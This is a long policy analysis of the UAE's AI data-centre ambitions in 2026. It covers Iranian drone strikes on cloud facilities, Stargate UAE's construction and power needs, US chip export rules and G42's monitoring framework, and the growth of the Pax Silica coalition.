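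A helium shortage is the most direct way for a war in the Gulf to slow chip production in South Korea or Taiwan, but it would probably have to last a long time. Helium is a small part of the cost of an advanced chip, so chipmakers can outbid most other users. They can also recycle more helium and buy it from the United States, another large producer. Nvidia told investors during the war that the supply chain for its networking products "has not been significantly impacted", but warned that this could change if the conflict grew or dragged on (Inc. Arabia's *Record data center demand lifts Nvidia up*). Its statement did not cover the processors that the UAE most wants.

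The closure of the strait affects shipments of those processors less than shipments of equipment for the buildings that house them. Suppliers usually send AI servers by air, so closed airspace delays them more than a closed sea route does. Transformers, generators and cooling equipment are much heavier and mostly come by ship. Importers can land them on the UAE's east coast, outside the strait, and truck them to Abu Dhabi, but this takes longer and adds to insurance costs.

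### The case against the Gulf

For years the main American worry about chips in Abu Dhabi was that someone would divert them to China. The strikes raised a more basic worry, that drones could hit the data centres themselves. Atalan points out in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that AWS designed the physical security of its data centres mainly to keep out intruders. Fences and guards don't stop drones. An attack drone can cost tens of thousands of dollars, while Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project.

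Cloud companies usually guard against losing a data centre by running several. This works well against accidents, which rarely hit two zones at once, but Iran struck two of AWS's three UAE zones on the same day. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. Backups in another country would protect data from such attacks, and most customers had them or made them in time.

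Operators of a campus for training AI models can copy a half-trained model abroad every few hours, so they would lose little work in an attack. To replace destroyed chips, however, they would have to buy new ones, wait for delivery and perhaps persuade the Commerce Department to allow another shipment. Putting so many chips on one site makes it a more valuable target, but also makes it easier to defend with missiles and radar than dozens of buildings spread around Dubai.

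Joseph Farsakh, writing for CSIS, argues that the UAE's closeness to Washington caused much of the danger. He says the UAE bet most explicitly on the United States and Israel, and that Iran attacked the more cautious Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely. But strikes still stopped gas production in Qatar, where Goldman Sachs projected losses of up to 14% of GDP, nearly three times the figure for the UAE. Although Qatar had hedged for years, it had a large American base and a lot of gas equipment within Iran's range.

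The American military's use of commercial clouds strengthens Farsakh's case. He writes that the AWS infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American operations. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* is more guarded, reporting that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. A cloud company can host military and banking customers in different countries, so the military's use of AWS does not by itself show what was running in the buildings Iran hit, and Iran may not have known or cared. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating Gulf investment in data centres as a "loyalty test" and then making the centres useful to its armed forces.

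Some customers looked for capacity outside the Gulf. Atalan reports that Indian data-centre companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, and that AWS and Microsoft explored moving work from the UAE and Oman to India and Singapore. The inquiries amount to as much as half the planned capacity of Stargate UAE, but they may not lead to contracts. Atalan expects delays, higher insurance costs and more backups abroad, but does not expect the Gulf states to give up on AI. He proposes that they back up one another's data centres, which would help if a single site failed. His other suggestion, spare capacity in India, Singapore or the United States, looks safer because Iran has attacked several Gulf states at once.

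### How companies and governments responded

Most companies with investments in the region said they would stay. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with the Qatar Investment Authority would go ahead. AWS said it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE. A speaker at a forum in June said that big companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*).

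In September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The Journal described the deal as apparently stalled. The war is an obvious possible reason, but a tenant might also hold out over price or chip delivery dates.

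Nvidia has been the most consistently confident. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said early in the war that the company was "100% in the Middle East", though he was mainly reassuring its staff in Israel (Calcalist). In May Marc Domenech, a regional vice president, rejected the idea that the fighting was slowing investment, saying "I think it's the opposite" (The National, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, 2026). He said the war had made "sovereign AI", systems a country controls itself, seem more urgent.

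On 14 October, within days of Rezaei's threat, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said that the company's plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). In line with this, Nvidia and the Saudi company Humain announced plans that month to install around 27,000 GPUs, starting before the end of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

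But Nvidia sells chips and usually leaves the buildings to others. If a drone destroys a data centre, the owner and its insurers bear most of the loss, and Nvidia may sell the replacement chips. Its willingness to keep selling is therefore good evidence that Gulf customers are still buying, but not that the sites are safe. The sovereign AI that Domenech describes also involves a trade-off. A government that keeps its data at home is less exposed to foreign pressure, but it may be more exposed to data loss, since the AWS customers who permanently lost data were those who had kept it in one place.

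The Emirati government also carried on, sending G42 and MGX to the Pax Silica summit in Washington during the ceasefire in June. In July, when the fighting resumed, the Commerce Department eased its rules on exporting American chips to the UAE, giving the country's help against Iran as one of its reasons. The war also made those chips harder to protect once they arrived.

In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026), Mohammed Soliman, who had defended the chip partnership in 2025, criticised the proposal to move AI work out of the region. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence think tank, also thinks that the incentives to build in the Gulf "remain for now" (RUSI's *Iran and the Middle East*). This seems right as long as developers elsewhere struggle to find electricity. A company that can get a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi years before it could get one in Virginia may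 accept considerable risk, especially if an Emirati partner owns the building.

### Pax Silica and defence

Pax Silica gave the UAE no military protection. The Declaration's clause on critical infrastructure is about owners and suppliers, not armed attack. The text does not oblige signatories to defend each other, and the coalition has no forces or military command. The UAE relied on its own air defences and its older military ties with the United States. Those ties also put the country at risk, because the Gulf states that host American bases became targets, as Markovic notes.

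Helberg suggested in January that chips and data centres would replace oil as the reason for America's security role in the Gulf. The United States has more at stake in Abu Dhabi when American companies run data centres there. That American presence was supposed to make the data centres safer, but it also gave Iran a reason to attack them. The war began with a decision by the United States and Israel, both founders of Pax Silica, and CSIS says Gulf governments were not meaningfully consulted beforehand.

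Signing the Declaration probably added little to that danger. Iran's list named American companies' facilities, including some in Bahrain, and the UAE had hosted American troops and American data centres for years before January 2026. Pax Silica could be more useful after an attack. Atalan suggests that Gulf states keep backup capacity in places including the United States, India and Singapore, which are all signatories. Governments could agree in advance on where Emirati data may go and how quickly the owner of a destroyed cluster can get licences for new chips, but the Declaration does not settle either matter.

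## Chip deliveries and the Abu Dhabi campus in 2026

In May 2026, during the ceasefire with Iran, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba announced that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE and that more were on the way. UAE Preferred's *UAE Advances AI Ambitions with First Nvidia Chip Shipment* (2026) links the delivery to G42 and Stargate UAE but does not say how many chips arrived or who owned them. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026), by Almheiri, the Emirati commercial attaché in Washington, also does not give the number of chips.

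The batch was the first under the May 2025 partnership, but Microsoft already had thousands of Nvidia chips in its own data centres in the UAE. Every shipment still needed a licence in May 2026, so this one must have come under an earlier approval. That was most likely G42's November 2025 approval for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. If so, the first chips arrived about six months after they were approved.

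It is also unclear where the chips went. Khazna Data Centres, the G42 company building the campus, did not finish the first two buildings until December. The chips may have gone to another of G42's data centres, or into halls that were ready before the rest. G42 had a strong reason not to leave them in storage, since Nvidia releases a faster model about once a year.

Al Otaiba treated the delivery as proof of loyalty. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," he said, in remarks quoted by the UAE Embassy. His description fits the UAE's purchases of advanced chips but not its purchases of mobile networks.

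### The July rule

On 10 July the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to the Emirati government, G42, Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, wrote that the change would boost relations and bring American technology firms more revenue. The rule does not limit quantities, so G42 can now buy far more than 35,000 chips if Nvidia will sell them.

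Other Emirati buyers gained much less. Removing the UAE from Country Group D:4 would have freed every Emirati buyer from the licence requirement, so Commerce wrote a new one for the UAE alone. A start-up in Dubai still needs a licence that a start-up in Warsaw does not, even though the UAE and Poland are now both in the favourable Country Group A:5. Both the company that receives the chips and every end user must be on the approved list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) predicts that the rule will become the template for other Gulf states.

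For MGX, which is not on the list, Commerce wrote only that it "intends to favorably review" applications for chips and servers bound for the UAE. Morgan Lewis notes that this statement does not authorise anything by itself, so MGX's suppliers still have to apply.

G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approval beyond 6 April 2027 if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, according to the Federal Register. The rule does not define the phrase. Becoming a US company might mean setting up an American parent company, moving the headquarters or selling control to American investors. Abu Dhabi is unlikely to give up control of its main AI company, but it might accept an American parent, which US prosecutors and regulators could easily pursue if G42 broke the rules.

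If G42 applies, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require anyone to consult the Defense Department, which can normally review licence applications. The State Department runs Pax Silica, so the UAE's standing in the coalition could help G42, at least informally.

No public licensing decision has cited Pax Silica as a reason. Commerce approved the Microsoft and G42 licences of autumn 2025 before the coalition existed. The July rule does not mention Pax Silica, and neither does the accompanying announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The announcement bases the UAE's new status on defence cooperation, and it bases the chip approvals on the May 2025 framework. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise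 to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Commerce keeps individual licences confidential, so one could mention Pax Silica without the public knowing.

Since July, deliveries have also become harder for outsiders to track. Commerce no longer has to approve G42's purchases, so it has no approvals to announce. Exporters still report shipments to the US government, which does not publish who bought what.

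### Who owns and runs the campus

G42 pays for the buildings of Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. This fits Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's promise that American companies would be in charge. But OpenAI had still not signed a lease in September 2026. If it never does, G42 will have to find another tenant. The obvious candidates are the other American companies on Commerce's list, because they can bring their own chips without a licence.

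The site's operator may not own the chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that a G42 spokesperson insisted the company could safely both house and own the most advanced chips. This was in the autumn of 2025, when Commerce was licensing only American operators. The November licence gave G42 the right to own them. The campus could therefore end up with G42's chips in some halls and its American tenants' chips in others, and Washington would have different means of pressure over each.

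Construction has gone fairly well, considering that Iran has threatened to destroy the site. In December 2025 more than 5,000 people were working there and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, said then that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June the target had moved to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

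On 8 December Khazna announced that it had finished two buildings for those 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them. Commissioning means testing the power, cooling and networks under load before customers move in, and it can take months at a large site, so the campus had probably not begun to serve customers by then.

| Part of the campus | Capacity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
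| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Built, in commissioning |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | Khazna preparing for the next phase |
| Rest of the campus | 4 GW | Planned, with a possible change of layout |

In October 2025, G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). There seems to be no expected completion date for the campus's remaining four gigawatts.

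### 200 or 500 megawatts

The UAE Embassy has said that the first 500 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would come online in 2026. G42 has always given a figure of 200 megawatts, but that is only for the first part of Stargate UAE, and the campus has room for other tenants. The embassy has not said who would use the other 300 megawatts.

The embassy's figure now seems too optimistic. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the two finished buildings as the site's first 200 megawatts of computing capacity, so nothing else on the campus seems to have been ready before them. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. That would bring the total to only 300 megawatts. The embassy may have meant the electricity supply due to reach the campus by the end of the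 year, which can be much larger than the capacity of the finished buildings.

### Power supply and a possible redesign

At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Running continuously at five gigawatts, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year. The four reactors at the Barakah nuclear plant produce roughly that much, but homes and businesses already use it, so the UAE would have to add the equivalent of another Barakah or burn a lot more gas.

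The campus is to run on solar, nuclear and gas power, and supplying solar power around the clock takes a lot of equipment. In January 2025 the state energy company Masdar announced a project to supply one gigawatt day and night. Because solar panels produce nothing at night, the project needs 5.2 gigawatts of them and a very large set of batteries. That gigawatt would be enough for Stargate UAE but for only a fifth of the campus. The existing grid can probably handle the first 200 megawatts.

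The four gigawatts beyond Stargate UAE may not all be in one place. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was redrawing the plan as a network of smaller sites after the Iranian attacks, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Ideas under discussion included underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, air defences around the sites and space inside mountains for the most sensitive military work. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

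Splitting the campus would matter most for training very large models, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and work best close together. Answering users' questions is easier to spread over several sites. G42 has described the campus in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* as a hub for "low-latency inferencing", which means running finished models for nearby users. A dispersed network could do this about as well, but would cost more.

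### From chips to megawatts

Governments announce chips by number and data centres by megawatts, so it is hard to tell how much of a site a licence would fill. G42's approval for 35,000 GB300s is an example.

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so 35,000 chips fill about 486 racks. Server makers give a full rack's power draw as 132 to 140 kilowatts. At the higher figure, the racks need about 68 megawatts. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses might add 30% in a hot climate, though this varies by site. The total would then be about 88 megawatts.

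| Compared with | Racks only (68 MW) | With cooling and losses (88 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, 200 MW | 34% | 44% |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Telecompaper describes the 200 megawatts as computing capacity, which normally excludes cooling, so the racks-only column is probably the right one. On that basis, the chips licensed in November would use about a third of the first stage's capacity. The full stage would need roughly 103,000 GB300s, and the whole campus would need more than seventy licences the size of November's.

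A Saudi project gives a rough check. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain plans to install around 27,000 Nvidia GPUs and develop up to 84 megawatts. That is about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate G42's 35,000 chips would need 109 megawatts, a little over half of the first stage. The Saudi figure is probably higher because the 84 megawatts is an upper limit, and it may also include newer chips or room to expand.

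On either estimate, G42 could not have filled its first two buildings with chips under the licence it held when the UAE joined Pax Silica. It needed more licences, a tenant with its own licence, or a change in the rules. The July rule solved this problem at least until April.

### How the United States checks on the chips

The oldest method is inspection. The US Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. The officer can count racks and compare the equipment's serial numbers with the export papers, but sees the site only on the day of the visit and has to cover an entire busy trading hub. Inspections would also take longer if the UAE replaced one campus with many smaller sites.

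G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. G42 screens staff before they can work there, controls who can enter the halls or log in to the machines, records what they do, and keeps regulated equipment separate from the rest. The controls follow a standard US government catalogue. G42 said in a statement carried by AAP that the environment is approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

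The Common Operating Picture is supposed to add continuous monitoring. G42 announced the framework in February 2026, the day before Jacob Helberg testified in Congress, but stated only an "intent to develop and implement" it. The company wants to confirm at any time where each regulated chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised. It also plans to track use at the level of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads or writes, and to protect the records with cryptography so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

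The announcement links the framework to Pax Silica, and G42 offers the framework as a blueprint for other coalition countries. This is the clearest case of Pax Silica affecting how an Emirati company handles its chips, but the first steps came earlier. G42 had already mentioned a common operating picture in its statement on the November licence.

G42 does not seem to have published the technical details. One way for a monitoring system to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a server in a known place and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Timing can distinguish a chip in Abu Dhabi from one in Shenzhen, but it cannot reliably distinguish between neighboring buildings. If someone unplugs a chip, the replies stop, which alerts inspectors but does not show them where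 the chip has gone.

Monitoring can also show how much work an account is doing. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an accurate record of activity would make such a run easy to see. Smaller jobs are harder to judge because a token count does not show what the text was about, and an operator who reads customers' text to find out will soon lose those who care about confidentiality.

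Identifying the real customer is the hardest part. G42 cannot tell from the records whether a company renting 500 chips in Dubai is acting for someone in Beijing, so it still depends on its know-your-customer checks. Monitoring also cannot track what leaves the building. A trained model is a file, so a customer can copy it and use it on other machines.

*White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Helberg told the House Foreign Affairs Committee the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance". Even a system that worked perfectly could not provide that. It is also uncertain how much American officials will see for themselves. The embassy says the system gives visibility to "US partners", who could be officials or companies, while G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators. Officials would have to trust G42 much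 less if they held a copy of the original records and could send inspectors without warning than if they received summaries from the company.

No outside test of the system seems to be public yet. *Verifying The Stack*, a July 2026 paper from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, cites G42's framework in discussing how to verify the use of American chips abroad. The paper discloses that its team helped to design the environment behind the framework while working at another firm. The same team is the Commerce-approved security consultant for a supercomputer at a Saudi university. The team is not best placed to judge a system it helped to design, though independent reviewers are hard to find because few people have experience of this work.

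### Doubts in Washington

Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule the day Commerce announced it and called for Lutnick to testify about the risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). She objected mainly to the sentence about MGX, the fund in the Trump family's stablecoin deal. Commerce gave general reasons for treating the UAE better but did not explain why it named this fund, so her suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss.

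The other large worry is still that the chips could end up in Chinese hands. When members of the House committee asked Helberg how the United States would prevent this, he replied that the UAE "has worked to address those concerns" whenever US officials had raised them about particular transactions. He added that the US had similar concerns about most of its partners, including Canada. His answer suggests that the Emirati government cooperates when asked, but it also confirms that US officials had concerns about several transactions.

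The July rule made conditions on G42 harder to enforce in one respect, because it lists no security or reporting requirements for chips that G42 buys without a licence. The requirements in the November licence presumably still apply to the chips G42 bought under it. The two governments may have privately agreed on requirements for licence-free purchases, and G42 has promised to keep its regulated chips in the secure environment anyway, but the Common Operating Picture is voluntary.

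Commerce still requires sellers to get a licence if they know that the chips are going to a prohibited user or purpose, and Morgan Lewis notes that "knowing" includes being aware that this is highly probable. The expiry date is probably the stronger safeguard. G42 wants many more chips than it has, so it has good reason to get its monitoring working before April. The threat of expiry will weaken as the halls fill with chips, because letting the approval lapse would stop only new deliveries.

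On the older objection that more of the chips should stay in the United States, Commerce wrote that the new access would not compromise the building of American digital infrastructure and pointed to the UAE's matching investments, but it gave no figures for either claim. Almheiri mentions that Core42 is tripling its data-centre capacity in the United States but gives no starting figure, so this does not show that the UAE is matching there what it builds at home.

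Other critics would prefer general rules to deals with individual companies. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, devotes a chapter to what the Gulf agreements leave uncertain and calls for a move "From Transactions to Frameworks". The July rule is only a partial move in that direction. It gives any company in the UAE a procedure for seeking approval, but Commerce decides requests case by case and has treated MGX favourably without publishing a test for doing so.

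In November, members of both parties in Congress were trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. If it passes, the law would require every exporter to do part of what G42 now offers voluntarily, and American officials would no longer depend on G42's system to learn where its chips are.

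## February to July 2026: how the coalition grew and what the UAE did in it

Pax Silica grew from nine signatories to 25 while G42 built the Abu Dhabi campus under bilateral deals. The UAE took part in the coalition's main meetings, and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's largest state funds, joined its investment scheme.

### The minerals framework

On 4 February 2026, three weeks after the signing in Abu Dhabi, the State Department hosted more than fifty governments for a meeting on critical minerals. Jacob Helberg had invited Saeed Al Hajeri, The National reported, but Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, the Emirati investment minister, signed a framework with Helberg there to secure the two countries' supply of critical minerals, including rare earths. The framework was bilateral and separate from Pax Silica, and many other countries signed similar agreements. S&P Global's *US signs 11 critical mineral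 frameworks, MOUs to strengthen supply chain* (2026) lists partners including Argentina, Guinea and the Cook Islands, while CSIS's *Critical Minerals Ministerial Introduces New International Cooperation Strategy* puts the number of agreements at 13.

The two governments intend to choose priority projects together and, within six months, "take steps to provide financing" to projects in each country, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and United States Sign Framework to Strengthen Secure Supply* (2026). Buyers in both countries would get the output. The governments can offer loans, guarantees, equity, insurance or offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a mine or refinery will produce. These agreements can be as useful as cash because banks lend more readily to a refinery that has already sold its output.

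The deadline made this more definite than anything the two sides had announced in January. The delegations had then discussed investing in third countries, but the framework's financing clause covers projects in the UAE and the United States. The UAE has little ore, so a project there would probably be a refinery or a recycling plant that runs on imports. That would suit the coalition, which is short of refineries.

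The six months ended on 4 August, and neither government seems to have named a project. Almheiri did not mention one when she listed the partnership's results on 1 July. The war with Iran may have caused a delay, since few investors would commit to an Emirati refinery while ships could not reliably bring it ore. The deadline was also worded so loosely that officials could have met it with preparatory talks.

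Alsuwaidi and Helberg also agreed to cooperate on "enhanced review of asset sales on national security grounds". Such reviews could affect the UAE's ties to China, because a government can use them to stop a Chinese company from buying a mine or refinery. The embassy's summary does not explain what the reviews would involve, or whether they would also apply to Emirati funds buying American mines.

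At the meeting, Vice President JD Vance proposed a guaranteed minimum price for minerals, which the Declaration lacks. Members of a trading bloc would set a reference price for each mineral at each stage of production and maintain it with adjustable tariffs. For example, if the reference price were $100 a kilogram and a Chinese refiner offered the metal for $70, a tariff of about $30 would remove the refiner's price advantage. The United States needs partners for this because it is a small customer. CSIS puts the US share of world consumption at 5.1% for nickel and 1.7% for rare earths.

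CSIS also points out that tariffs would not lower the operating costs of refineries outside China, and that manufacturers would pay more for their materials. The UAE would need its partners in the Gulf customs union to agree to such tariffs. Its framework with Washington mentions only exploring "high-standard market mechanisms", which leaves it free to stay out of the bloc.

### The investor consortium

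Helberg announced the Pax Silica Investor Consortium on 23 March, in the fourth week of the war. Its founding members were Mubadala, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and SoftBank, which is also a partner in Stargate UAE. According to The National (2026), Helberg said the members would keep the minerals, ports, factories and energy assets behind the chip supply chain "in trusted hands". In practice this means buying or financing them before a Chinese company does.

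The State Department would administer the consortium, and taking part would be voluntary. Eastland and Arroyo report in *US to commit $250 million toward supply chain investment fund* that Helberg said officials and investors would "get together in a room", go through an existing list of projects and discuss joint investments. He did not publish the list. The top priorities were energy and rare earths. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had just shown the danger of relying on a single route. James Danly, the deputy energy secretary, would lead the work on energy.

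Reports of the consortium's size vary. Helberg said the founding members together managed more than $1 trillion in assets. *Trump, global investors launch mineral, energy consortium* (Northey and Anchondo, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the consortium aimed to raise $1 trillion, while Tom's Hardware cited the same newspaper for a target of $4 trillion. Assets under management include everything a fund already owns, such as shares, airports and office buildings, and very little of that is available for a new refinery. None of these totals should be read as money for Pax Silica.

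The only sum any government has attached to the scheme is the American $250 million, about 0.025% of $1 trillion. That money was still only planned in March, when the State Department said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" it from foreign assistance, according to The Tribune's *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. That amount could pay for feasibility studies or absorb some early losses on a few projects, which might persuade larger investors to follow.

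EnterpriseAM noted at the time that Mubadala had not disclosed its share, and no figure seems to have appeared since. None of the three founding investors immediately answered Bloomberg's questions about the announcement. Mubadala may have privately promised a specific amount, or it may only have agreed to consider projects case by case. Helberg's description of the meetings fits the second possibility better.

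The clearest sign of spending so far is a call for proposals from the State Department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs (2026), which closed on 20 August. It offered around three awards from the Pax Fund, each between $1 million and $50 million. The money is for a project to speed up shipping through Panama, rather than for energy or rare earths, which Helberg had called priorities. Bean puts the project's cost at $50 billion, but that is 200 times the size of the fund and must be a slip for $50 million.

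Helberg defended the light structure, saying that Pax Silica had "minimal bureaucracy" and was about projects rather than governance. This is a reasonable way to start, and large investors would probably dislike having a committee of twenty governments vote on their purchases. But the light structure makes the consortium hard to judge until it buys something. After the June summit, Bean found few tangible outcomes and thought the consortium needed "a few early wins".

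A separate US–UAE working group on AI was due to meet in Washington on 26 March, three days after the announcement. The 2025 AI Acceleration Partnership had called for this group, so it would have existed without Pax Silica. Helberg said the war had made its work "even more meaningful" and praised the courage of the Emiratis, whose country was under Iranian missile and drone attack.

### Who joined

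India signed on 20 February while hosting the international AI Impact Summit. Indian opposition politicians had criticised the government when the country was not in the founding group. The Carnegie Endowment considers the summit a fitting occasion because the Declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors only once. Sweden signed in March at the visitor centre of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston.

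| Date in 2026 | New signatories | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | India | Engineers, chip designers and a very large market |
| 17 March | Sweden | Mobile network equipment |
| 16 and 17 April | Finland, the Philippines | Network equipment; nickel and chip packaging |
| 6 May | Norway | Cheap hydropower |
| Late June | EU, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama | Chipmaking machines, lithium, copper, shipping and the Panama Canal |
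| 31 July | Italy | Machinery and power chips |

Some lists add El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal to the June group, and the published totals differ. Jewish Insider reported 22 signatories on the first day of the summit. The next day, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten new countries for the week. Those ten and the 14 that had signed by May make 24, and Italy would bring the total to the 25 that ITIF gives for August.

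The Netherlands was the most valuable addition, because it dominates chipmaking equipment. Taiwan had not signed, so the coalition still depended on a non-member for the most advanced chips. Chile, Argentina and the Philippines brought minerals, which the founders other than Australia mostly lacked. Much of their ore still goes to Chinese refiners, and joining the coalition does not by itself create refining capacity elsewhere.

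Countries that joined still had disputes with Washington. On the trip when the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, complained to American officials and lawmakers about the Match Act, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). That bill would press allies to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. Germany signed while facing an American trade investigation into what it pays for medicines. The UAE had faced a similar problem in January, when Trump threatened a tariff on countries that trade with Iran.

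### Europe's hesitation

The EU took three months to agree on a step the UAE had taken with no visible public debate. According to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*, the European Commission asked member states on 27 March for permission to negotiate, and France was ready to vote against it. The governments postponed the decision. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reported that French critics called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonise" Europe, though France disputed that it alone had held up the decision.

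The dispute was about autonomy. MLex's *EU splits on US-led initiative* described a trade-off between access to AI chips and greater exposure to American export policy. Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, reported fears that membership could limit the EU's freedom to make its own rules. Helberg made these fears easier to believe. In April, according to Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026), he attacked the EU's technology regulation and said the Americans would not stay politely silent because "we are not politely invested".

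The Commission won over the doubters with guarantees about how the EU would handle the initiative. France and others wanted the Council, where national governments sit, to have a steering role, and Agence Europe reported that the Commission gave final assurances on this in early June. National representatives approved the decision on 3 June "without discussion", according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Declaration itself did not change, so Europe's governments gained more control over the Commission but not over Washington.

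The two sides then described the result differently. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty" and mentions the Commission's new plan to strengthen European chipmaking. According to Brussels Report (2026), Helberg told the Financial Times that the coalition would promote "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to the "digital sovereignty" in a United Nations agreement, which he thought would lead countries to duplicate each other's investments. Helberg could therefore see a new European chip factory as duplication even if the Commission counted it as sovereignty.

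Emirati leaders also talk about sovereign AI, but they have less to protect from American influence. The UAE has no general AI law like the EU's and no chip industry, and it had already accepted American conditions on its data centres. The EU could hesitate because buyers in most member states, unlike Emirati buyers in January 2026, did not need a licence for each shipment of chips.

### The Philippine zone

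When the Philippines joined in April, it agreed with Washington to plan an industrial zone of about 4,000 acres (1,620 hectares) in New Clark City, on former American military land about 100 kilometres north of Manila. Factories there would process minerals, package chips and make electronics. Helberg called it an American answer to China's Belt and Road, led by private companies instead of the state-owned ones China had used.

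The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 April that the zone would operate under American law and have diplomatic protection. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency that owns the land, rejected this when Helberg visited the site on 18 May. "That's their request, but we did not agree to that," he said, according to The Star's *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub* (2026). BusinessWorld's *BCDA rejects US jurisdiction claims on AI hub* also reported that his agency would approve the plans and treat the zone as a regular business contract.

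Helberg wanted to reassure investors that a change of government in either country would not endanger their money. In Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026), he indicates that one option for the talks was to treat the site as diplomatic property, like an embassy. That status alone would not quite achieve what the Journal described. The host country's police may not enter an embassy without permission, but the embassy is still on the host's territory and local law still applies there, so a zone under American law would have been a larger concession.

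A week after the visit, Helberg said his remarks had been taken out of context and Washington wanted legal certainty, not diplomatic immunity. Bingcang's account is more specific and matches the Journal's earlier report, so American negotiators had probably asked for some kind of special status. The governments have two years to settle the terms. A long lease and an international arbitration clause could give investors much of the certainty Helberg wants, and neither requires American law.

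Bingcang's agency repeated in July that the project would follow Philippine law, according to SunStar's *Planned Pax Silica project heeds national, international laws* (2026). More than 20 American companies had expressed interest by May, and Helberg expected construction to start within about a year. Farmers' groups and environmental campaigners oppose the zone. Other critics fear that poorer members will supply ore and cheap labour while richer ones keep design and fabrication. The Lowy Institute treats this concern as a reason for Manila to bargain hard over training and technology transfer.

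American negotiators have sought different kinds of control in different countries. In Israel they got a draft 99-year lease for the Fort Foundry One technology park. In the Philippines they seem to have asked for special legal status and failed to get it. There is no sign that they asked for either in Abu Dhabi, where Emirati law applies to the campus and the United States has influence through export rules, which let it withhold chips from a data centre that breaks its conditions. It has no comparable leverage over a nickel refinery in Luzon, which probably explains why its negotiators wanted special legal status for the site there.

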